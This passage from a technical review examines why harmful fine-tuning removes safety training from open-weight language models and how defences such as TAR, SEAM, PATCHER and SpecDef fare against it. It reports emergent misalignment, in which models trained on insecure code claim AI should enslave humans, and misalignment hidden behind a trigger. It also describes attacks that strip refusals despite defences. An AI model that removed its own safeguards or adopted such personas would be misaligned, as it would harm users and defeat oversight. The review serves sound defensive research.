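The models still learned most harmless tasks about as well as with ordinary training, although Llama-2's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the opening tokens are central to how fine-tuning removes refusal. However, the defence only works when the defender controls the training.

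Training a model to refuse later in its replies helped less. The training used 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When a reply was started with five harmful tokens, the share of harmful continuations fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent, and the quality of ordinary answers dropped only slightly. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed the model's refusals, though less completely in several cases. The shortcut helps explain why refusal disappears so fast, but a model without it is still vulnerable.

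The shortcut also results from the training method and is not a fixed property of networks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a method that presents the examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. This made the models more resistant to attacks on the opening of a reply, which is a different test from fine-tuning.

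A model can detect harmful content even in replies it does not refuse to write. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies and examined the model's activity there. The activity distinguished harmful from harmless text, and did so more clearly as the harmful reply grew longer.

### A thin layer over an old ability

Another explanation is that fine-tuning leaves what a model learned earlier mostly intact and adds a small adjustment on top. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call this adjustment a wrapper in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. If *f*(*x*) is the output of the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is a simple function.

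In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer to count how often the letter *a* occurred in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model seems to have solved the new task by counting the *a*s and adding one. Deleting 5 to 15 units restored its ability to count *a* and made it worse at the new task. A simple probe could still read the number of *a*s from the model's internal activity. These results were clearest when training changed the weights in small steps, as fine-tuning usually does.

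Jain and colleagues also took language models that write children's stories, trained them to stop including plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they used a model that had never seen stories with twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for that model and for one of the retrained models that started from the same level.

| Training steps | Model that had unlearned twists | Model that had never learned them |
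|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 |

The two models behaved alike at first, but the one that had once learned about twists recovered much faster. Safety training may similarly leave a model's harmful abilities in place, so a little further training can bring them back.

In these experiments the wrapper often occupied only a few units. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a case where the adjustment was spread through the whole network and was still easy to remove. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alignment method, to train a GPT-2 model to avoid toxic language. DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The training cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

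The training hardly changed any part of the network. Every group of weights still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the units that promote toxic words were still there. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in activity that kept those units from switching on. Hinton and colleagues described this conspiracy effect in 1986.

Lee and colleagues then made 7 of the model's roughly 98,000 feed-forward units respond more strongly. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The learned restraint was distributed across the network, as the protection claim requires, but strengthening those 7 units overpowered the combined effect of the small changes behind it without reversing them all.

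Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that reduced activity in toxic units accounts for only part of DPO's effect on toxicity. In four models, they set the 256 units most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activity after DPO. This produced 23.9 per cent of DPO's effect in a GPT-2 model, 16.5 per cent in Mistral, 3.1 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 2.5 per cent in Gemma 2. The rest came from small shifts in feed-forward units throughout the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of the units contributed less to toxicity, and the others contributed more.

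It is therefore unclear whether changing a few units could also undo DPO in the larger models. But DPO's change, though spread across many units, followed a simple overall pattern that could be reproduced from a single direction. Yang and colleagues adjusted the activity of many units according to how each unit's output aligned with a single toxicity direction. With suitable settings, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though one measure of text quality was somewhat lower.

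Lee and colleagues suspect that the wrappers in the earlier experiments occupied few units because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. DPO does, which encourages many small changes rather than a few large ones. If so, standard alignment methods may produce distributed values because they change the underlying model as little as possible, and those values may not be any harder to remove.

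### Drifting back towards the original data

A model learns to predict text from an enormous pretraining dataset and gets its values from a much smaller one. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that because of this difference in size, further training tends to return the model to the behaviour it learned from the larger dataset. They call this property elasticity.

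In this argument, the model is treated as a way of compressing text. A program that uses a model's predictions can store a word with probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Better prediction therefore means better compression. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and small savings per word on a huge dataset add up to more than large savings per word on a tiny one. When the model also has to fit new data, its compression of the small dataset therefore gets worse.

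Let |*D*₁| be the size of the pretraining dataset and |*D*₂| the size of the alignment dataset. Adding a small amount of other data makes the model fit both of them less well. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the fit to the alignment data worsens faster by a factor proportional to |*D*₁|/|*D*₂|. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer one stretches less:

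|*D*₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |*D*₂| × Δ₂

Here Δ is the change in the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and each dataset. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as much.

That ratio does not predict how any real model will behave. The proof assumes that the model trains on all the data together, but real models train on pretraining data first and alignment data later, and recent training often has a disproportionate influence. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues acknowledge as the theory's main limitation.

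Their experiments are easier to relate to tampering. To test whether models resist alignment, they saved three versions of a model at successive stages of training. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, so some were negligible. The two directions also used different answers, so the error may have been lower because the earlier versions wrote text that was easier to learn.

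To test how quickly models return to an earlier state, the researchers trained Llama-2 and Gemma models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples. They repeated the test with positive film reviews followed by negative ones. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but they lost that advantage faster and ended up scoring lower. The decline was steep and then levelled off, which is consistent with a return to an earlier state. Unsafe examples would have made the models less safe even without elasticity, so only the shape of the decline is evidence for it.

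The initial fall was steeper in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 500 million, and steeper after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion. If values were more tightly connected to the rest of the network in more capable models, larger and better-trained models should have lost them more slowly. However, larger models may learn more quickly from new examples of any kind, and 7 billion weights is small by current standards.

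Elasticity also suggests that a value supported throughout the pretraining data would be harder to remove than one added at the end, because stiffness in the spring comparison comes from the amount of data. The experiments did not test this.

### Insecure code and unrelated moral questions

The attacks described so far train a model directly on the behaviour the attacker wants. In February 2025, Betley and others reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could also change its answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* and reviewed what other researchers had found since.

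Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes but didn't mention them. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to rate the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent before fine-tuning. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and recommendations of violence. The model also did worse on tests of truthfulness and of ethical choices in social situations.

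The rate of misaligned answers depended strongly on the model. It was about 50 per cent for the more recent GPT-4.1 and far lower for weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. In 2026, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models, the larger of which has 397 billion weights. Alignment scores fell in all four. The Qwen models received only low-rank updates, so the effect didn't require unrestricted changes to every weight.

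Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did training on the insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The insecure code was identical in both cases, so Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect came from the intention it implied. A model that secretly gives users dangerous code is behaving like a malicious assistant, and training may strengthen that general character along with the specific habit.

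The insecure-code models became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with such requests stopped refusing but did not become broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning can therefore change refusal and other values separately. A test that measured only refusal would have missed most of the damage from training on insecure code.

The effect doesn't depend on code either. Training on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, also produced it, most strongly when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. Other researchers obtained misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent by training models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. The effect also appeared in a model that had never received alignment training, so flaws in how companies align their chatbots can't be the only cause. The rates in that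 model are less certain because it answered in code, which made insecure programming hard to separate from wider misalignment.

These results come from a small, selected set of questions, and most of GPT-4o's answers after the training were still acceptable. Betley and colleagues caution that the tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The results still show that training on a narrow set of examples can shift a wide range of expressed values.

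### Why one narrow push moves many values

A likely reason is that different kinds of harmful behaviour share part of their mechanism. Suppose that *g*₁ is the gradient for writing insecure code and *g*₂ is the gradient for giving a malicious answer to some unrelated question, with

*g*₁ = *s* + *r*₁ and *g*₂ = *s* + *r*₂

The shared part is *s*, while *r*₁ and *r*₂ belong to one behaviour each. If the three parts are at right angles to one another, a small training step along −*g*₁ reduces the error for insecure code in proportion to ‖*s*‖² + ‖*r*₁‖² and the error for the malicious answer in proportion to ‖*s*‖². If *s* has length 3 and *r*₁ has length 4, those numbers are 25 and 9. The error for the malicious answer then falls 36 per cent as much as the error for insecure code, although no training example included a malicious answer. The step also affects every other behaviour that contains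 *s*.

The follow-up studies that Betley and colleagues review support this view. Turner and others found in 2025 that a single rank-one update was enough to produce emergent misalignment. Soligo and others reduced the misalignment by suppressing a direction in the model's activity. Wang and others used sparse autoencoders to identify the features that such training strengthens. One of these features corresponded to a toxic character, and after the training it became active even on requests unrelated to code.

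*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how narrow training shifted a model's activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The two shifts overlapped moderately to strongly. The model's activity on a test question before the narrow training also helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, so the misalignment spread along a structure that already existed in the model. None of the different training schedules tested produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned.

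This entangles values mostly with each other rather than with abilities. If a model's mathematical skill doesn't depend on *s*, shifting the model along *s* won't affect that skill. Even where values and abilities share directions, training can often change one and keep the other. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions that amplified both useful and harmful training did not contain an unusually large part of the weight changes. They interpret these as directions to which the whole model is sensitive. A tamperer whose examples combine harmful content with competent writing can use that sensitivity to train both.

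This sharing does make precise tampering harder. Someone who only wanted a model to write insecure code might end up with one that also praises dictators, which users would soon notice. But the effect can be contained. Betley and colleagues made the misalignment appear only when a trigger was present, and training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code did not produce it. Wang and others found that insecure examples had to make up at least 75 per cent of the training data to cause broad misalignment.

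The shared part also makes the change easier to reverse. Wang and others greatly reduced misalignment in models by training them further on a smaller number of harmless examples, even when those examples covered one narrow task in a different field from the original training. In the calculation above, any harmless training that pushes against *s* weakens every behaviour that depends on it. The original values had evidently not disappeared, just as the story-writing models had not lost the ability to write plot twists. A developer can repair an accidentally misaligned model this way, but cannot retrain a copy that someone else has downloaded and deliberately changed.

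## Training methods meant to make values hard to remove

The developer of an open-weight model can't control what other people do to their copies, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. Ordinary training doesn't seem to provide this protection, but a developer could train a model to resist tampering, and perhaps create the entanglement assumed in the protection claim.

### Rehearsing the attack

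The best-known method of this kind is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR trains a model to be safe after an attack as well as before one. Let θ be the model's weights and δ the change that a simulated attack makes to them. TAR minimises

λ*T*(θ + δ) + μ*R*(θ)

*T* measures how well the attack has worked. For refusal, it is the DPO error, which is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. *R* measures damage to the model's ordinary abilities. It combines the error in predicting harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and its original activations. The numbers λ and μ set the balance.

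Training starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, TAR copies the model, trains the copy on hostile data for 64 steps and computes the gradient of *T* at the copy's new weights. It then uses that gradient to update the original model and discards the copy. An exact calculation would also account for how δ depends on θ, because an attack that starts from different weights ends at different weights, but this would require tracing the dependence back through all 64 steps. TAR treats δ as a constant, an approximation that takes much less computation.

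The choice of *T* mattered a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to keep a model from relearning dangerous knowledge by making the attacker's training error as large as possible, but the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then came back down. When *T* instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over many possible words, training eventually blocked the simulated attack over its whole length.

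Tests of TAR used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and up to 26 attacks, which typically lasted 500 steps. On four-option questions about biosecurity, the unprotected model scored 70.5 per cent. TAR lowered this to 28.1 per cent, and after the attacks the score averaged 35.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With the best of the other methods, the attacks raised the score from 29.9 to 61.3 per cent. But TAR also lowered the score on unrelated subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

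The results for refusal, which is closer to a value, were much weaker. After five kinds of tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time on average with the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent with the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, even before any tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against low-rank training and against some step sizes that were not used in TAR's own training.

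### Making harmful learning destructive

TAR is designed to keep an attack from working, while "self-destructing" models let the attack proceed but are ruined by it. Henderson and others proposed such models in 2023, and *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) developed the idea for large language models. Its method, SEAM, is the closest thing to a direct test of protective entanglement because it deliberately ties harmful learning to a loss of ability.

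Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, and *g*ᵤ the gradient of its error on useful ones. As in the calculation for backdoors, a training step of size η on harmful answers changes the error on useful ones by approximately

−η(*g*ₕ · *g*ᵤ)

If the gradients point in opposite directions, the dot product is negative and every step towards harmful answers makes useful answers worse. SEAM therefore minimises

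*F* + α*S* + β cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ᵤ)

The cosine is −1 when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. *F* rewards the model for making harmful answers unlikely, so that an attacker needs more steps to bring them back and does more damage in the process. *S* is the error on examples of refusal, and reducing it keeps the model stable and safe in normal use. α and β are weighting coefficients.

Minimising the cosine requires knowing the curvature, which is how the gradients change as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, a full table of curvatures would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Wang and colleagues avoid building this table by moving the weights very slightly in a chosen direction, recomputing the gradient and dividing the difference by the size of the move. Even so, the cosine term roughly triples the training time.

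The tests of SEAM used the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 and five attacks of increasing strength. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's score from 0 to 100, and ability is the average percentage on four tests, where guessing would give roughly 25.

| Attack | Harmfulness, ordinary | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, ordinary | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
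| Weakest | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| Third | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The ordinary model became harmful but kept almost all of its ability, as in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. The SEAM model stayed safe under weak attacks but collapsed under strong ones, producing strings of disconnected words. Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed model was extremely hard to restore. When they left out the cosine term, attacks hardly affected the model's ability, so that term caused the collapse.

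This shows that a developer can link a value to general ability, at least along the path of a standard attack. The link is also selective, since the SEAM model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as the ordinary model. It reached 94.4 per cent on classifying film reviews, compared with 94.0 for the ordinary model, and 17.3 per cent on mathematics problems, compared with 18.8. The link also held for kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on. When the training covered seven categories of harmful request and the attack used only the others, the strongest attack still reduced the model's general ability to 26.6 per cent.

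### How much room the opposition leaves

Opposed gradients make the attacker's most obvious update destructive, but not every update. If the cosine between *g*ₕ and *g*ᵤ is *c*, the part of *g*ₕ at right angles to *g*ᵤ has a squared length of (1 − *c*²)‖*g*ₕ‖². When *c* is −0.6, that is 64 per cent of the squared length of *g*ₕ. A small step along this part would still make harmful answers more probable and, to a first approximation, would not affect useful ones. This is the same kind of clean edit as in the four-weight memory, and only a cosine of exactly −1 would rule it out. A real attacker would have to protect more than one direction, though, because useful ability has many parts and *g*ᵤ is only their average.

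An experiment with mixed data suggests that the collapse is avoidable. When harmful examples made up a fifth of an otherwise harmless dataset, the SEAM model's ability after the attack was 50.8 per cent, almost the same as before, presumably because the harmless examples counteracted the damage. But its harmfulness score reached only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the ordinary model, so SEAM resisted this attack, one of the weaker ones, without self-destructing. Wang and colleagues say that SEAM also withstood an attack with an added term for harmless tasks, but they leave it to future research to test attacks designed specifically to preserve ability.

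*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports a less favourable outside test of SEAM, on a newer Llama model with 8 billion weights. After harmful fine-tuning, 73.4 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 76.6 per cent for the undefended model and 50.4 per cent for one trained with TAR. A second model judged whether each answer was harmful, so the attacked SEAM model could evidently still write more than disconnected words. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on different data from the original, which may have prevented the link between harm and ability from forming properly. If so, the method depends heavily on details that a developer would have to get right before release.

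### Disturbing harmful representations

A third family of defences works on activations instead of gradients. Representation noising trains a model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, pushes those activations to right angles with the original model's. In both cases, the later layers should no longer receive the information needed to produce a harmful answer.

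These methods can leave a model's ordinary abilities almost unchanged. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, a Llama 3 model scored 8.0 for conversation with rerouting and 8.1 without it. But after tampering, harmful requests succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the model without this defence. A related method that scrambles the activity behind dangerous knowledge lowered the biosecurity score to 31.2 per cent, and the attacks raised it back to 64.9 per cent.

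Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the gradients. In a model with representation noising, the gradients from separate batches of harmful examples pointed in scattered directions, but their sum still resembled the gradient from harmless examples. The random parts of the gradients tended to cancel while the matching parts added up, so a longer or stronger attack could make steady progress. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two-dimensional plots of gradients that have many more dimensions.

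Spreading refusal over more of the reply has a similar limit. The extended training that Qi, Panda and colleagues tested raises the probability of refusing after a harmful opening,

*p*(refusal | *x*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ)

for various lengths *k*, where *x* is the request and *h*₁ to *h*ₖ are the opening tokens of a harmful answer. But the formula concerns the model's behaviour at its current weights. Nothing in it penalises a model whose refusals disappear after a small change to those weights, and fine-tuning still removed them. The methods that disturb representations have the same gap, because they scramble harmful activity in the released model without rehearsing what happens when someone trains it to unscramble that activity.

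### Longer rehearsals

If rehearsal helps, longer rehearsals might help more. The obstacle is cost, because TAR simulates fresh attacks for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, introduced a cheaper method called PATCHER. It simulates one attack of 300 steps, records the total change δ and reuses it for 1,000 updates. These updates minimise

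α*L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α)*L*(θ)

where *L* is the error on safe answers to harmful requests. The model therefore learns to stay safe both as it is and after someone adds δ to its weights. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the improved model. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 simulated attack steps, whereas a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

A piece of theory supports this design. Suppose that the real attack will last *N* steps and the rehearsal lasts *M*, with *M* no greater than *N*. The relative error in the gradient that the defender trains on is then at most about

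η(*aN* + *b*(*N* − *M*))

where *a* and *b* depend on how sharply the errors curve. Longer rehearsals shrink the second term. Reusing δ adds an error proportional to η², which is much smaller when η is small. But the first term remains even when the rehearsal is as long as the real attack. It comes from treating δ as a constant, the same shortcut that TAR takes, and it grows with the length of the attack. The proof also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and step size as the rehearsal.

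The experiments show how much that last assumption matters. The main tests used a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and an attack of 2,000 training steps on a dataset of one-fifth harmful examples and four-fifths mathematics problems. For each of three sets of harmful test requests, the table gives the percentage that succeeded after the attack, with ordinary safety training first in each pair and PATCHER second.

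| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source used in rehearsals | 56.0 → 18.2 | 38.8 → 18.1 | 58.6 → 26.5 |
| An unfamiliar source | 70.4 → 37.1 | 29.8 → 18.8 | 66.6 → 47.8 |
| Another unfamiliar source | 76.1 → 71.4 | 25.2 → 15.7 | 71.1 → 57.3 |

With familiar data, PATCHER cut the number of successful requests by more than half. With the least familiar data, it hardly changed the result on one test and helped only moderately on the others. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

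Rehearsed attacks of 50 steps gave no robust protection. Lengthening them improved the results quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. The suggested explanation is that a rehearsed attack and a real one on different data diverge as they continue, so a longer rehearsal matches the real attack less closely.

PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training, and used about a quarter more memory. Running the attack and defence side by side cut the time to 1.55 hours but raised the total memory from 44 to 91 gigabytes. The defended model could still learn mathematics about as well as before. These results are encouraging for a young method, but the attack dataset was a fairly mild test because four-fifths of it was mathematics problems.

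### Searching for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defences under the same conditions. It covers nine kinds of tampering: two that fine-tune on harmless data, six that fine-tune on harmful data in different ways, and one that alters the model's internal activity as it runs. They applied these to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most harmful one that stayed within the 10 per cent limit on lost ability.

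Every model's worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 on the scale from 0 to 1. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The three most effective kinds of tampering had similar results, averaging between 0.81 and 0.84. In a smaller set of trials, larger models showed no sign of being more resistant to tampering. One attack brought a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

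This result is especially relevant to entanglement because the search limited how much ability the model could lose. Under that limit, it still found a highly harmful version of one Qwen3 model. When the search ignored ability and only maximised harmfulness, the same model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. An experimenter who saw only that second run might conclude that the model's refusals were inseparable from its knowledge. The loss of ability depended on how carefully the experimenter chose the change, as it did when Wei and colleagues deleted weights from Llama-2.

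Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks and released. Most of these were about as easy to tamper with as the original. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but the released TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. A model trained with contrastive representation learning, an extension of circuit breaking, still scored 0.45. It resisted accidental tampering somewhat better, with an average harmfulness of 0.26 instead of 0.35, but did no better against malicious tampering.

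Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, making another 21 defended versions. None withstood the full set of attacks while staying useful. On two of the models, four of the defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by at most 0.04. One of these four, SDD, like SEAM, aims to make a model's answers worse when someone fine-tunes it for harm. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to less than 0.1, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

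The defences might have failed because they were badly tuned, so Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against a deliberately weakened attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2 per cent harmful. Tuning Booster, a defence that simulates a single harmful training step, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama 3 model. Tuning a version of TAR on another Llama 3 model cut it from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every defence, tuned or not.

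Such a defence could therefore protect a developer worried about customers who fine-tune a model on mostly harmless data, but it would do little against someone who wanted to remove the model's refusals and could try several times.

### Why authors and outsiders get different results

According to a review by Casper and colleagues, developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, while outsiders find resistance to several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues give both figures in steps, which exaggerates the gap because a training step usually processes several examples. With eight examples per step, 10,000 examples make only 1,250 steps.

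The rest of the gap is real, and much of it comes from how developers and outside testers choose their attacks. Casper and colleagues note that defences trained on simulated tampering each train against a narrow class of attacks. Developers then tend to test a defence on attacks that resemble the ones used in training. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying their attacks widely, and they added new ones when they found some that broke early versions of TAR. This made the final method stronger, but it also meant that some of the test attacks had influenced TAR's design, while an outside tester's attacks had not.

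Tamirisa and colleagues' main figures are averages over many attacks, whereas TamperBench's main figure is the worst case. The worst case matters because an attacker needs only one success. If a defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping any one attack, and attacks succeed or fail independently, its chance of stopping all of 40 attacks is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Real attacks are not independent, but a defence can easily look strong on average and weak once an attacker has tried many attacks.

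How ability is measured can also change which defenses look effective. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) tested how well 11 models resisted relearning dangerous biological knowledge. They measured safety as the error rate on biology questions, so a model that couldn't answer anything would count as perfectly safe. They multiplied safety by ability every 100 steps of an attack and averaged the products, so that a model could score well only if it had both at the same time. TAR came last, at 0.145, because its ability was so low. An undefended Llama model scored 0.316, the version with rerouting 0.297, and one trained with disturbances to its internal activity 0.321. The gain from 0.316 to 0.321 is negligible, given that each test had only 100 questions.

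Outsiders can also test a defence unfairly, often by applying it to a model it wasn't developed on, with settings designed for another. Researchers who compare a new method with older ones have little incentive to tune the older ones. In the PATCHER experiments, for example, a model trained with TAR complied with 91.2 per cent of harmful requests on one test, compared with 56.0 per cent for ordinary safety training. The setup may explain that result more than TAR does. Hossain and colleagues' results are better evidence because their defences were tuned and still failed against the full attack.

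These tests also need to cover threats other than fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues found in May 2026 that defences built against fine-tuning also fail against simpler changes that need no training. A defence that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps may still not be a serious obstacle, since Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

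### Whether any method created entanglement

TAR and PATCHER are designed to make refusal survive changes to the weights, and the representation methods to make harmful information unavailable. Most of these defences were not meant to entangle refusal with ability, so when one fails, it shows that refusal can be removed despite the defence, but doesn't show that a link between refusal and ability has broken. TAR's low ability scores aren't evidence of a link either. Protective entanglement would leave a model fully capable until someone tampered with it, but the released TAR model had lost most of its advantage before the attack began.

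SEAM did create such a link, so protective entanglement has been achieved at least once. The ordinary and SEAM models started with nearly equal ability, but the same attacks ruined only the SEAM model, and removing one term from the training objective removed the effect. However, the link seems to hold mainly under the attacks the training was designed for. Mixing in harmless data avoided the collapse, and in the outside test, a SEAM model complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning.

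Another possibility is that an attack gradually removes the link between harmful training and loss of ability. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and useful answers point in opposite directions at the weights the developer releases, but both gradients change with every training step. After a few hundred steps they could be at right angles, and further harmful training would then no longer damage the model's ability. An experimenter could test this by tracking the cosine between the gradients during a successful attack. If it stayed close to −1 while the model kept its ability, the gradient for useful answers must have left out some of what keeps a model useful. If it rose towards zero, the attack had removed the link. If it was never strongly negative, SEAM's training had failed to create the link.

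For the protection claim to hold, every change Δ that removes the value must also reduce the model's ability, including changes that an attacker finds by searching for exceptions. This requires much more than an opposed pair of gradients. SEAM penalises one direction at a time in a space with billions of dimensions. Structural value alignment, an untested proposal to tie a value to each new ability as the model learns it, aims for a broader link, but an attacker could search for exceptions to that link too.

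## What could resist an informed attacker

Experiments alone can't guarantee that a defence is secure, because even one that withstood every attack in TamperBench could still fall to an attack nobody had tried. So far, no defence has withstood them all. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem mathematically in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They show how a developer can make a model extremely hard to train further, then prove that an informed attacker can undo this with moderate effort.

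### Why steep curvature slows training

Training moves the weights in small steps against the gradient of the error. Curvature, the rate at which that gradient changes, limits how large a step can safely be. Suppose that a weight is a distance *w* from its best value and that the error is ½*Lw*², where *L* is the curvature. The gradient is then *Lw*, and a step of size η changes the distance to

(1 − η*L*)*w*

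If the step size η times the curvature *L* is greater than 2, each step overshoots the best value and lands further from it than it started. Any step size below 2 works when the curvature is 1, but the step size has to be below 0.000002 when the curvature is 1,000,000.

A network's loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, and in plain gradient descent the sharpest curvature limits the step size for every direction. At a step size of 0.000001, a weight with a curvature of 1 covers a millionth of the remaining distance per step, so it needs about 693,000 steps to get halfway. A developer could therefore slow harmful training by making the curvature extremely high in just a few directions. Very small steps may even have no effect, because computers store weights with limited precision.

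Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow training. A developer could place the weights in a trap that training can't escape, or start them far from any harmful version of the model. But such traps are rare and hard to find in deep networks, and a pretrained model is already close to weights that suit most new tasks.

### Stretching a layer and compensating for it

A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values measure the amount of stretch. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number α, which can be a million or more. Beside each of these layers it inserts another that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. If *W* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ is the original matrix, with its singular values in Σ, and Σ′ holds the enlarged values, then

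*W* = (*U*Σ(Σ′)⁻¹*U*ᵀ)(*U*Σ′*V*ᵀ)

The two new matrices multiply to give *W*, so the model's answers stay the same.

An example with single numbers shows why training becomes so difficult. Suppose part of a network computes *bax*, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so its output is 3*x*. Changing *a* to 3,000,000 and *b* to 0.000001 leaves the output the same. But adding 0.001 to *b* now changes the output by 3,000*x* instead of 0.003*x*, so a training step that once adjusted the output slightly now ruins it.

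Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Even with α at a billion, scores on general tests changed by no more than about one point. They then tried to restore biological knowledge that earlier training had suppressed. With α at 10,000, the model collapsed within about 20 steps in every run, at every learning rate (the step size of training) they tested. They defined collapse as a doubling of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

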